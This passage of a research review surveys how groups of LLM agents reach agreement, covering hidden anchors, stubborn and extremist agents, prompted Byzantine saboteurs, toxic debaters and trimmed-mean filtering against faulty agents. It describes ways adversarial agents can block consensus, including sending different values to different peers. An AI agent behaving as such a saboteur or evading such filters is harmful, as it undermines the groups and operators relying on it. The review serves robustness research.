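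These measurements show that the agents do more than average opinions, but they don't show whether agents ignore distant ones. Dhayalkar reports how λ varies with the wording of the message but doesn't report how it varies with distance. An agent could give distant peers very little weight most of the time and still occasionally move away from them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues provide better evidence on whether agents ignore distant opinions, although their models are different.

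Averaging can still describe some LLM discussions fairly well. He and colleagues fitted two averaging models to their agents' discussions of Noah's character. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 followed both models closely, while Mistral Large fitted worst. However, they chose the weights to match discussions that had already taken place, which is easier than predicting new ones.

### Hidden anchors

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, suggest a reason why opinions leave the hull. In their model, each agent has an anchor, an opinion of its own that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbours say. With one neighbour j, agent i's opinion changes as follows:

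xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α · [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] + βᵢ · [bᵢ − xᵢ(t)]

Here bᵢ is the anchor, α is the strength of the neighbour's pull and βᵢ is the strength of the anchor's pull. The model reduces to ordinary averaging when βᵢ = 0 and to the Friedkin-Johnsen model when the anchor equals the agent's starting opinion. In both cases opinions stay within their starting range, but an anchor outside that range can draw them out of it.

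For example, suppose two agents start at 0.4 and 0.6, both have an anchor at 0.9, α is 0.25 and β is 0.3. After one round they are at 0.60 and 0.64, so the second agent is above every starting opinion. After two rounds they are at 0.700 and 0.708, within 0.01 of each other, but their average takes 11 rounds to come within 0.01 of the anchor. This is because the gap between the agents shrinks by 80 per cent each round, while the distance from their average to the anchor shrinks by only 30 per cent.

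Pokharel and Dantu tested the model on medical diagnosis. Three agents read a list of symptoms, gave probabilities for the five diseases they thought most likely, and then revised their answers for five rounds. Each agent saw only one other agent's previous answer. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three language models. An agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the group's highest starting value in 77 per cent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent with gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

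The difference between the models depends heavily on the threshold. All three left the hull by more than 0.02 in about three quarters of runs, and Llama stood out only at the threshold of 0.10.

An anchor can be fitted to almost any set of discussions, so predicting a new discussion is a stricter test. For Llama, anchors estimated from two runs of a case explained on average 44 per cent of the variation in the third run's changes, against about 5 per cent for the averaging models. For Qwen, anchors did no better than the averaging models, and for gpt-oss they did worse than predicting the average change every time. Hidden anchors therefore have good support only in Llama. Even for Llama, Pokharel and Dantu infer the anchor from the agents' answers and don't show that anything inside the model corresponds to it.

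It can also be reasonable for agents to leave the hull, the range spanned by their opinions. If two doctors examine a patient independently and each becomes 70 per cent confident in a diagnosis that started at even odds, their combined evidence justifies about 84 per cent confidence, so both should end above 70. This justification is weak in the diagnosis experiment because all three agents ran on the same model and read the same symptoms, so their agreement added little independent evidence.

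Results on ordinary political and personal topics also fit the idea of an anchor. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, two agents discussing a topic usually converged towards a particular opinion for that topic. Most of the movement came in the first round, and agents further from that opinion moved more. With Grok, however, the gap between the two agents stayed about the same.

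An agent whose prompt assigned it an extreme opinion may therefore become more moderate with little influence from others. This is a problem for experiments on exclusion, because an extreme agent that returns from a suspension with a more moderate opinion might have changed just as much without it.

### The speed of agreement and the final opinion

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) found that the communication network strongly affected how fast LLM agents agreed. This is compatible with Dhayalkar's finding that the network had almost no effect on which opinion the group reached.

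Yazici and colleagues placed 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network for 80 rounds. The topics included bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia, and each agent started for, neutral or against. In every round, an agent read its own last message and those of its neighbours. The prompt told it how much weight to give each message, with open-minded agents giving their own opinion 60 per cent of the weight and self-confident ones 80 per cent. A separate language model scored the messages, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

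On bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, close to an exponential curve. Under plain averaging, the speed of such a decline depends on the table of weights that the agents give one another. A number calculated from this table, its second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, gives the fraction of disagreement that remains after each round in the long run. If that fraction is ρ, the disagreement halves in

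ln 2 / (−ln ρ)

rounds. This is about 3 rounds for ρ = 0.8, 7 for ρ = 0.9 and 14 for ρ = 0.95. Better-connected networks usually have a smaller ρ. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured closely matched this formula.

The match may partly reflect the prompts, in which the researchers told agents to average with particular weights. Without the numerical self-weights, the average final standard deviation doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. By Dhayalkar's threshold of 0.12, the average group would count as in consensus only with the weights. The researchers also told agents to take their neighbours into account however far apart they were, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would ignore distant opinions without that instruction.

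In averaging theory, a group's final opinion should be a weighted average of its starting opinions, with more weight for better-connected agents. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, this prediction was right 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin often turned against it, while those that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the bias was in the opposite direction.

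Dhayalkar's large simulations cover 27 networks, from disconnected to dense. Connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average opinion. The starting opinions and the share of stubborn agents explained more, but never more than 23 per cent. In the real groups of 12 agents, changing the network moved the final opinion on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82.

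However, this is a weak test of the older theory, because connectivity mainly determines how fast a group agrees in plain averaging too. If starting opinions are unrelated to who is connected to whom, a large group in any connected network will usually end close to its starting average, so we would not expect connectivity to predict the final opinion. The starting average often failed to predict it as well, which is stronger evidence against averaging. With the two smallest Qwen models, groups that started at an average of 0.3 ended in the same place as groups that started at 0.7.

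A small bias in each exchange is enough to cause this. If every round raises the group's average by b, then after T rounds the average is

m(T) = min{1, m(0) + T · b}

With a bias of b = 0.02 per round, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 1 after 35 rounds, and one that starts at 0.7 reaches it after 15. These figures are rough because the real bias varies with the opinions and the claim. The wording of messages can also change the bias. In simulated groups based on Qwen2.5-3B, the final average was 0.30 when messages sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure, even though the numbers in the messages followed the same rule in both cases.

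The network can affect the final opinion when like-minded agents are connected mainly to one another. Dhayalkar varied how many links agents had, but not whether those links joined like-minded agents. Cau, Failla and Rossetti did vary this in their Ship of Theseus debates. Their groups converged more easily when there were many links between the two sides, and could keep separate opinions when there were few. Having few links between the sides can therefore have a similar effect to a confidence bound, even if agents would respond to distant opinions when they read them.

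### Which models the measurements cover

None of these studies measures how a frontier model responds to peers at different distances. The largest model Dhayalkar tested has 9 billion parameters, and the largest Pokharel and Dantu tested has 70 billion. Dhayalkar's method is hard to apply to frontier models because it requires token probabilities, but researchers could repeat Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' method with a frontier model because it requires only written answers.

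It is hard to predict how stronger models would respond to distant opinions. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects*, smaller or less capable models tended to shift their opinions more, which suggests that stronger ones might respond less to any peer. Dhayalkar's results show no simple trend with size. Among the Qwen models, departures from the hull became less common from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, then more common again at 7 billion. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found drift in groups running on claude-opus-5, which shows that a much stronger model can also change its answers without any messages from peers, but not how it weighs a distant opinion.

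### What this means for exclusion

An extreme LLM agent can influence peers whose opinions are too distant for an agent in a bounded-confidence model to affect. Excluding it therefore removes its influence over the whole group, not just over agents within ε. This could slow agreement if the agent was persuading distant peers, or speed it up if the agent was driving them further away. These experiments didn't exclude any agents, so they can't show which effect is larger.

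Suspending an agent should be less likely to split a group of LLM agents permanently than a group in the plain models. In the three-agent example with ε = 0.35, the others were 0.4 away from agent C when it returned, so it never agreed with them. An LLM agent in C's position could still respond to them, though perhaps less often. For the same reason, a group of LLM agents depends less on a moderate who can hear both sides, if the two sides read each other's messages.

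Exclusion may also have less effect on the group's final opinion. In the Deffuant example with six agents, removing the agent at 1 lowered the average, and with it any consensus, from 0.5 to 0.4. In Dhayalkar's simulations with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, a change of 0.1 in the starting average moved the final average by only about 0.02 to 0.05. The effect was close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. If a group's final opinion depends mostly on the model's own bias, removing an agent that runs on the same model leaves that bias in place.

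The number of excluded agents could matter less gradually than in the averaging models. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents with a yes-or-no opinion what percentage of their peers disagreed. Few agents switched when opposition was low, but the share that switched rose steeply around a threshold. This threshold was above 70 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and below 50 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

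Suppose eight of an agent's ten peers disagree with it and its threshold is 70 per cent. Excluding three opponents leaves five among seven peers, or 71 per cent, so the agent is still likely to switch. Excluding a fourth leaves four among six, or 67 per cent, and the agent is now more likely to keep its opinion. If its switch would have completed a consensus, the fourth exclusion could prevent agreement even though the first three made little difference.

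## What do stubborn and extreme agents do to agreement in LLM groups?

Agents that never change their minds usually keep a group of LLM agents from full agreement, though the others may still agree among themselves. When the agents only need to coordinate, a large enough stubborn minority can win everyone over. None of the experiments below removes an agent partway through a discussion, so the nearest evidence on removal comes from comparing groups with and without stubborn agents. Most of these comparisons record whether a group agreed by a deadline, and only a few record how long agreement took.

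### Stubborn agents in groups of 10,000

In some of Dhayalkar's simulations of 10,000 agents, 1 to 10 per cent are stubborn. The simulation resets their opinion to 0.95 after every round, so they always treat the claim under discussion as almost certainly true. Each of the others hears from one random neighbour per round. Consensus again means a final standard deviation below 0.12. The last column of the table comes from separate groups of 12 real LLM agents.

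| Model | Consensus, no stubborn agents | Consensus, 10% stubborn | Final opinion on false claims, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 9.9% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7% | 16.7% | below 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% | 25.9% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 83.3% | 0.79 |

The average opinion moved by at most 0.15. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a group rather than capture it. Under plain averaging, they would have pulled the group most of the way to their own opinion of 0.95. If each agent moved halfway towards a random neighbour each round, and one neighbour in ten were stubborn, the gap would shrink by about 5 per cent per round. After the simulation's 30 rounds, agents that started at an average of 0.5 would average about 0.85.

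The claim about fragmentation is less secure, because the consensus criterion may count the stubborn agents themselves. Suppose a share p of the group sits at 0.95 and everyone else agrees perfectly on an opinion m below that. The standard deviation of the whole group is then

√(p · (1 − p)) · (0.95 − m)

With 10 per cent stubborn agents (p = 0.1), the standard deviation is 0.3 · (0.95 − m), where m is the opinion the other agents share. It is below 0.12 only if m is above 0.55. If the other 9,000 agents all agreed on 0.4, the standard deviation would be 0.165 and the run would fail. With 5 per cent stubborn agents, a unanimous majority would fail only if m were below about 0.40, and with 1 per cent it could never fail. These figures assume that the standard deviation includes the stubborn agents, but Dhayalkar doesn't say whether it does.

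The table shows the pattern one would expect if it does. Consensus collapsed in the four models whose groups reject false claims and so end far from 0.95. It fell much less in the two models whose groups tend to accept false claims.

But the criterion alone can't explain the whole drop in every model. The simulations use four claims, one true, two false and one uncertain, so each accounts for a quarter of the runs. Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2 groups stay high on the true claim, where stubborn agents at 0.95 would add little to the spread, so at least a quarter of their runs should still pass if the ordinary agents agree. Gemma-2's 25.9 per cent fits that, but Mistral's 9.9 per cent and Llama's 0 per cent are too low. In those two models, the stubborn agents probably did create some disagreement among the ordinary agents. Qwen2.5-3B groups end below 0.5 even on the true claim, so the criterion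 alone could account for their whole drop.

The shift in the average has the same problem. If it includes the stubborn agents, placing a tenth of a group at 0.95 when the rest are at 0.2 raises the average by 0.075 without changing the other agents' opinions.

Recalculating the spread among the ordinary agents alone would show how much of the effect is disagreement among them. Excluding the stubborn agents helps the others agree only if those others were disagreeing. Otherwise, it only changes which agents are counted, as in the Hegselmann-Krause group whose nine movable agents agreed from the start.

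### Agents that try to prevent agreement

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests how well LLM agents agree on a number when some of them are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily, including by working against agreement. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round the agents propose a number, give a reason and vote on whether to stop. The discussion ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result.

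Consensus is valid only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. A compromise, such as the average that a Deffuant group would settle on, therefore counts only if it matches an honest agent's starting number.

Agreement was unreliable even without Byzantine agents, although the agents had no reason to prefer any number. Across 600 runs with two Qwen3 models, only 41.6 per cent ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter one. The rate also fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16.

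Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, all running on the larger model. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Runs failed mostly because the honest agents ran out of time, and rarely because they stopped on a wrong or inconsistent result.

Some of this could come from the voting rule, since Byzantine agents count towards the total. If they never vote to stop, the honest agents have to supply all the votes:

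| Byzantine agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, a single hesitant honest agent can block the result. But the rule can't explain the collapse with only one Byzantine agent, because the honest agents then need six votes, the same as with none. A more likely cause is that the honest agents don't know which agents are Byzantine. Their instructions also say at one point that all agents must propose the same value to win, so an honest agent may keep waiting for an agent that will never agree.

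Removing a Byzantine agent would take away its messages and its place in the vote count. Suspending it would also stop its messages, but the agent might still be counted, depending on how the software treats absent agents. If four suspended agents still counted, all eight honest agents would have to vote to stop for the discussion to end.

### The effect of a warning

Groups without saboteurs also agreed less often when they were warned about possible sabotage. Berdoz and colleagues gave honest groups one of two prompts. With the larger model, the valid consensus rate was 59.1 per cent when the prompt warned that Byzantine agents might be present and 75.4 per cent with the second prompt. Groups given the second prompt also converged in half the time. The paper describes this prompt as not mentioning Byzantine agents, but the printed version tells agents that there are none and that everyone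 is cooperative. The gap therefore measures the difference between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt that didn't mention Byzantine agents might produce a rate somewhere between the two.

Bounded-confidence models have no equivalent of this, because their agents respond to the opinions they see and have no beliefs about one another's motives. A modeller could imitate a warning by giving every agent a smaller ε, but would have to choose how much smaller, since nothing in the model would cause ε to change.

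The result suggests that what the remaining agents learn about an exclusion could affect agreement as much as the exclusion itself. Telling them that a saboteur has been caught might make them suspect there are more. Telling them that everyone left is cooperative might help them agree faster. No experiment here tests either message after a real exclusion.

### Hostile debates take longer

The most direct measurement of time to agreement comes from *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026). Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold had pairs of LLM agents debate controversial topics, with each agent trying to convince the other. They varied how toxic one agent's language was and counted the arguments exchanged until the debate ended.

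| Model | Average length, no toxicity | Average length, highest level tested | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 9.45 | 11.82 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 7.69 | 13.37 | 74% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 8.28 | 20.11 | 143% |

Because of refusals, Llama produced too few heavily toxic debates, so its figure is for moderate toxicity. GPT-OSS's moderately toxic debates were already 63 per cent longer than its polite ones. The smallest model slowed down most, but the three models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason. More toxicity didn't always make debates longer, since Mistral's were longer with mild toxicity than with moderate.

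Debate length also varied much more. For Mistral, the standard deviation rose from 3 arguments to about 16, so a few very long debates account for part of the higher average.

Toxic agents won more often than polite ones. This seems to conflict with the remote-work experiment by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, in which a dismissive sentence made a post less persuasive. Perhaps a hostile message persuades less at first, but the polite agent eventually gives in when the debate continues until one agent concedes.

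In these debates, the same disagreement ends sooner when both agents are polite. The debates can't show what removing the hostile agent would do, because only one agent would be left. If an agent causes trouble through its tone, getting it to rephrase its messages might save the time a ban is meant to save, and the group would still hear the agent's arguments.

### One extremist or ten

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tested whether the number of extremists matters. In one scenario, 104 agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash react to a financial crisis by rating, for example, how willing they are to withdraw their savings or pass on rumours. The extremists are both extreme and stubborn, with ratings fixed at one end of the scale from 1 to 7. The researchers placed one, five or ten of them in the network and measured how far the average rating moved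 towards theirs.

| Extremists | Share of group | Shift, all agents | Shift, ordinary agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96% | 2.796 | 2.790 |
| 5 | 4.81% | 2.830 | 2.800 |
| 10 | 9.62% | 2.825 | 2.761 |

These are averages over the four questions in the main comparison. The shift is almost half the length of the scale and hardly depends on the number of extremists. The column for all agents rises slightly from one extremist to five, mostly because it includes the extremists' own ratings.

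Taken at face value, the table implies that removing nine of the ten extremists would achieve almost nothing. It can't show what removing the last one would do, because the starting point for every row is a survey taken before the agents interacted, and no group without extremists discussed the crisis. Agents asked about a banking panic for five rounds might become more alarmed on their own, like the drifting agents in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' study.

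The flat result could also be due to how messages spread in the simulation. The extremists' narrative passes from neighbour to neighbour, and an agent that has received it can keep passing it on indefinitely. Each agent has about six neighbours, and some links run across the network, so one source can reach everyone in a few steps. More sources make the narrative spread faster at first but add little once it has reached the whole group.

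More extremists may have helped the group settle a little sooner, much as extra stubborn agents with the same opinion do under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, but the evidence is faint. After one round, the shifts in the three groups differed by up to 0.21, and by the fifth round the difference was 0.03. A group counted as settled once its average ratings changed by less than 0.15 between rounds. The group with ten extremists met that criterion in the fifth round, and the other two narrowly missed it.

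A group's opinions can settle without the agents agreeing. In an election scenario with five extremists, the standard deviation of the ordinary agents' final opinions was 1.2 to 1.5 points across the four models tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.20 to 0.25, well above Dhayalkar's threshold of 0.12.

In the election scenario, the size and duration of the shift also depended on the language model. Groups running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus shifted by 2.8 to 2.9 points and settled after two rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups shifted by 2.5 points in the first round but then moved most of the way back, settling only in the fifth round at a shift of 0.9 points. The extremists remained at the end of the scale, but that wasn't enough to keep the other agents from moving back.

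### A comparison with an extremist-free group

Chen and colleagues ran a proper control in one experiment, which tested cooperation instead of opinion. Agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The extremists always defected. Over five rounds, their presence lowered the share of cooperative choices from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9 to 65.4 per cent with GLM-4.7.

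Part of that fall comes from the extremists' own choices. Each round has 312 games, and so 624 choices. Five extremists with about six neighbours each make about 30 of those choices, and their opponents make another 30. Even if those 60 choices went from the usual rate of cooperation to all defections, the GPT-5.5 figure would fall by only about 9 percentage points, and it fell by 12. The remaining 3 points or so must come from games between ordinary agents, unless the extremists had unusually many neighbours. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation leaves about 5 points.

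So defection seems to have spread a little beyond the games with extremists, even though the agents knew which opponent they were facing. Leaving the extremists out helped more than their own behaviour explains. Removing them after the others had become suspicious might not help as much, since ordinary agents carry notes about earlier games from round to round.

### When a committed minority wins

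Stubborn agents can do more than block agreement if the others are rewarded for matching them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few games, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider group. Groups of 24 still settled on one shared name, and did so within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama-2-70B.

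The researchers then started groups from complete agreement on one of two names and added agents committed to the other. The group stayed mixed when the number of committed agents was below a threshold, called the critical mass, and switched completely when it reached that threshold. One name was harder to displace than the other because each model's groups tended to favour one of them.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favoured name | Needed to overturn the other name |
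|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama-3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any pressure.

Removing only some of the committed agents can prevent consensus if it leaves fewer than the critical mass needed to convert the group. Five committed agents brought a Claude 3.5 Sonnet group to complete agreement on their name. If an ordinary agent replaced one of them, the other four would be too few to convert the group in the 30 rounds allowed, but they would still refuse to use the old name, so the group would not reach consensus. Replacing all five would preserve the original agreement. In a few of the bounded-confidence examples, it was instead the larger stubborn group that failed to win everyone over.

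Most of the tested groups kept a shared name once every agent's memory contained only that name. Removing the committed agents after the switch would therefore usually be too late to restore the old name. Llama-3.1 groups are again the exception, and would probably drift back to the old name if the new one was less favoured.

Ashery and colleagues' consensus criterion has a weakness that Dhayalkar's may share. It requires 95 per cent of recent games to succeed. In a group of 24, each agent plays in one twelfth of the games, so one committed agent can hold the success rate to about 92 per cent, below the threshold, even when the other 23 agree completely. A group just below its critical mass may therefore have far less disagreement than "mixed" suggests.

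Critics have argued that such findings can't be told apart from data leakage, since the models may be repeating naming-game studies from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups favoured certain names even when individual agents started with no preference. The range of thresholds is another reason to doubt the leakage explanation. The best-known experiment with people found a critical mass of 25 per cent, so if models were simply repeating the literature, the threshold shouldn't be 2 per cent in one case and 67 per cent in another.

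### Why some minorities win and others don't

The naming game gives agents a reason to match their partners, and no name is more correct than another. Dhayalkar's agents judge factual claims on which the models already have leanings, and they are not rewarded for agreeing. These differences probably explain much of the contrast between capture in the naming game and fragmentation in Dhayalkar's groups. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that a single agent can pull a whole LLM group to its view if it is both stubborn and persuasive, whereas Dhayalkar's stubborn agents state a number without giving reasons.

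The updating rule also determines whether there is a threshold. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, let language models write and interpret the messages but stored each agent's opinion as a probability outside the model. A fixed formula moved that probability towards what the agent heard, with a pull back towards its starting opinion. When the committed share of a 20-agent group rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the majority's average opinion rose smoothly, with no threshold, and the researchers prove that their formula can't produce one. Removing any stubborn agent from such a group would make a modest difference, whereas in the naming game a removal has little effect unless it takes the committed share below the threshold.

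Even when the formula updated the agents' opinions, the choice of language model affected where a group agreed. Akbar and colleagues started groups without stubborn agents at an average opinion of 0.50. Groups using GPT-5.4 agreed on 0.50, but those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 0.15 and those using Llama-4-Scout on 0.01. The models slightly distorted opinions when turning them into text and back, and these errors accumulated because the agents accepted almost everything they heard. An experimenter who saw only the final opinion could easily mistake this drift for the influence of an extreme agent.

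### The position of stubborn agents

In most real systems, some agents talk to many more partners than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated the naming game on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using choice probabilities extracted from four language models. In groups of 10,000 on the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents had the most links, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links.

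These three groups of agents have nearly the same share of the network's link ends. The average agent has 8.6 links. The best-connected 3 per cent average over 50 links each, which gives them about 18 per cent of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents have about 16 per cent, and the least-connected 35 per cent, with about four links each, have about 17 per cent. If the simulation picks a random link for each game, committed agents seem to need about a sixth of all places in the games, however many agents that takes.

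Someone trying to protect an existing agreement should therefore look at how much the stubborn agents talk rather than how many there are. Removing one with 50 links would help as much as removing about a dozen with four links each.

But removal also deletes links, which can slow down everyone else. About 2.5 per cent of agents in this network have 36 links or more, and by the same arithmetic nearly 30 per cent of all links involve at least one of them. Sparse networks can be slow to agree. Groups based on QwQ-32B, one of the four models, took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long with four links per agent as they did when everyone could meet, but never more than 1.8 times as long with 16 links. Excluding well-connected agents from an already sparse network could therefore delay agreement among the rest, whatever opinions the excluded agents held. Passaro and colleagues didn't remove any agents,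 so the size of that delay is unknown. Replacing the excluded agents with ordinary ones in the same positions would avoid the delay.

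## Does filtering out extreme proposals help LLM agents agree?

Filtering out extreme proposals helped LLM agents agree a great deal more often in the one experiment that tests this directly. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest LLM agents to agree on an integer from 0 to 50 while two Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement. The honest agents agreed in all ten trials with filtering, compared with one of ten without it.

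It is harder to say whether filtering makes agreement faster. In theory the filter can slow agreement, and Anand and Pappas recorded only whether a group agreed by a deadline.

### Sorting and dropping

The filter comes from distributed computing, where engineers want computers to agree on a clock time or a sensor reading even if some are faulty. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986), every agent sends its number to all the others in each round. Each agent then sorts the numbers, including its own, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and calculates its new number from the rest. The value f is the largest number of faulty agents that the algorithm is designed to tolerate.

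Suppose five honest agents hold 18, 20, 23, 25 and 29, two Byzantine agents both report 50, and f is 2. The sorted list is

18, 20, 23, 25, 29, 50, 50

The plain average is 30.7, higher than any honest agent's number. The filter drops 18, 20 and both 50s, and the remaining three numbers average 25.7. It removes two honest numbers along with the two false ones because the agent can't tell which are false. But since at most f numbers are false, every remaining number must lie within the range of the honest numbers.

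Byzantine agents can also send different values to different agents. If they report 50 to one honest agent and 0 to another, the second agent averages 18, 20 and 23 after filtering and gets 20.3. The two honest agents are then 5.3 apart, less than half the honest agents' original spread of 11. With plain averaging, they would be at 30.7 and 16.4, further apart than any two honest agents were at the start.

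A common variant drops only numbers more extreme than the agent's own. The agent at 18 has nobody below it, so it drops just the two 50s and moves to 23, the average of all five honest numbers. The three-agent example at the start used this variant only at the upper end.

### Rank instead of distance

A confidence bound excludes numbers by their distance from the agent's own opinion, while the filter excludes them by rank. With a bound of 10, the agent at 23 would ignore both 50s, keep all the honest numbers and stay at 23, which is better than the filter's result of 25.7. If the Byzantine agents reported 33 instead, they would be inside the bound and pull the agent to 25.9. The filter would still give 25.7, since it doesn't matter how far out the dropped numbers are.

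The difference is larger for an honest agent with an extreme number. If the agent at 29 were at 45 instead, then with a bound of 10 the only other agents it would count are the two Byzantine agents at 50, so it would move towards them. With the filter, it would average 23, 25 and 45 and move to 31.

Filtering can also unite camps that a confidence bound would keep apart. If five agents are at 10 and five at 40, each agent drops two numbers from each end and averages three 10s and three 40s, so everyone agrees on 25 after one round. With a confidence bound below 30, nobody would move. But a minority of f or fewer agents at one end has no influence on the result. If only two of the ten agents were at 40, the filter would drop both, and the group would agree on 10.

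*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) combines the two ideas by using rank to set a distance cutoff. Instead of dropping a number further away than its cutoff, an agent treats it as if it were exactly at the cutoff. Each agent lowers its cutoff until this applies to twice as many neighbours as it assumes may be Byzantine.

They also show why one cutoff for the whole group can't guarantee consensus. Suppose one honest agent is at 1, the other honest agents are at 0, and the Byzantine agents also report 0. For safety, the cutoff has to affect at least as many links as the Byzantine agents have with honest ones. If the outlier has fewer honest neighbours than that number of links, the cutoff falls to zero and the outlier never moves. It then looks like the isolated agent at 0.9 in the first Hegselmann-Krause example, even though it would have moved toward the others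 if the cutoff had allowed it.

### How many agents and links the filter needs

On a complete network, where every agent hears every other, a group of N agents can withstand B Byzantine ones only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

An example with three agents shows why. A is at 20, B is at 30, and a Byzantine agent tells A "10" and B "40". A sees 10, 20 and 30, drops the highest and lowest, and stays at 20. B sees 20, 30 and 40 and stays at 30. A can't safely move because it doesn't know which of the other two agents is Byzantine. If the Byzantine agent reported 10, the honest numbers are 20 and 30, but if it reported 30, they are 10 and 20. Only 20 is within the honest range in both cases. If a fourth, honest agent joins at 20, B sees 20, 20, 30 and 40, drops one number from each end and moves to 25. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) proves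 the general version for agents that use only the latest numbers.

Sparser networks can fail to reach consensus even with enough honest agents. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) gives an example with no Byzantine agents. Half the agents start at 0 and half at 1, and each is linked to everyone in its own half and to one agent in the other. With f = 1, each agent discards the one value that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its value. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) uses the same kind of network to show that having many links does not guarantee consensus when agents discard some of the values they receive.

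Vaidya and colleagues illustrate this with a hypercube, a network shaped like a many-dimensional cube. In ten dimensions, it has 1,024 agents with ten links each. If the network is split in half along any dimension, every agent has exactly one link to the other half. If the two halves start at different numbers, a filter with f = 1 keeps them at those numbers permanently.

A sufficient condition is that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Researchers call such a network (2f+1)-robust. An agent may discard f numbers from the top and f from the bottom, so it needs one more outside neighbour to be sure of keeping at least one outside number. For f = 2, that means five outside neighbours. On a network without this property, a filter meant to protect consensus can create a permanent split, as a small ε does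 in the Hegselmann-Krause model.

### The cost in speed

Trimming adds no rounds when all agents receive the same numbers. They sort the same list and make the same cuts, so they reach the same result after one round, as they would with plain averaging. Byzantine agents cause delay when they send different numbers to different agents.

To limit the gap between agents, Dolev and colleagues have each agent average only the lowest number that survives the cut and every f-th one after it. The agent left with 23, 25 and 29 averages 23 and 29 to get 26, and the one left with 18, 20 and 23 averages 18 and 23 to get 20.5. These results are 5.5 apart, half the original spread. Averaging all the survivors left a slightly smaller gap here, but its worst case is worse. If the honest numbers had been 18, 18, 23, 29 and 29, it would have left a gap of 7.3, compared with 5.5 for Dolev and colleagues' method.

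With the extra step, the spread among honest agents shrinks in every round by at least a factor of

c = ⌊(N − 2f − 1) / f⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 19 agents this gives:

| Faulty agents allowed for (f) | Numbers left after the cut | Spread shrinks at least by | Rounds to go from a spread of 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | a factor of 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | a factor of 8 | 2 |
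| 4 | 11 | a factor of 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | a factor of 2 | 6 |
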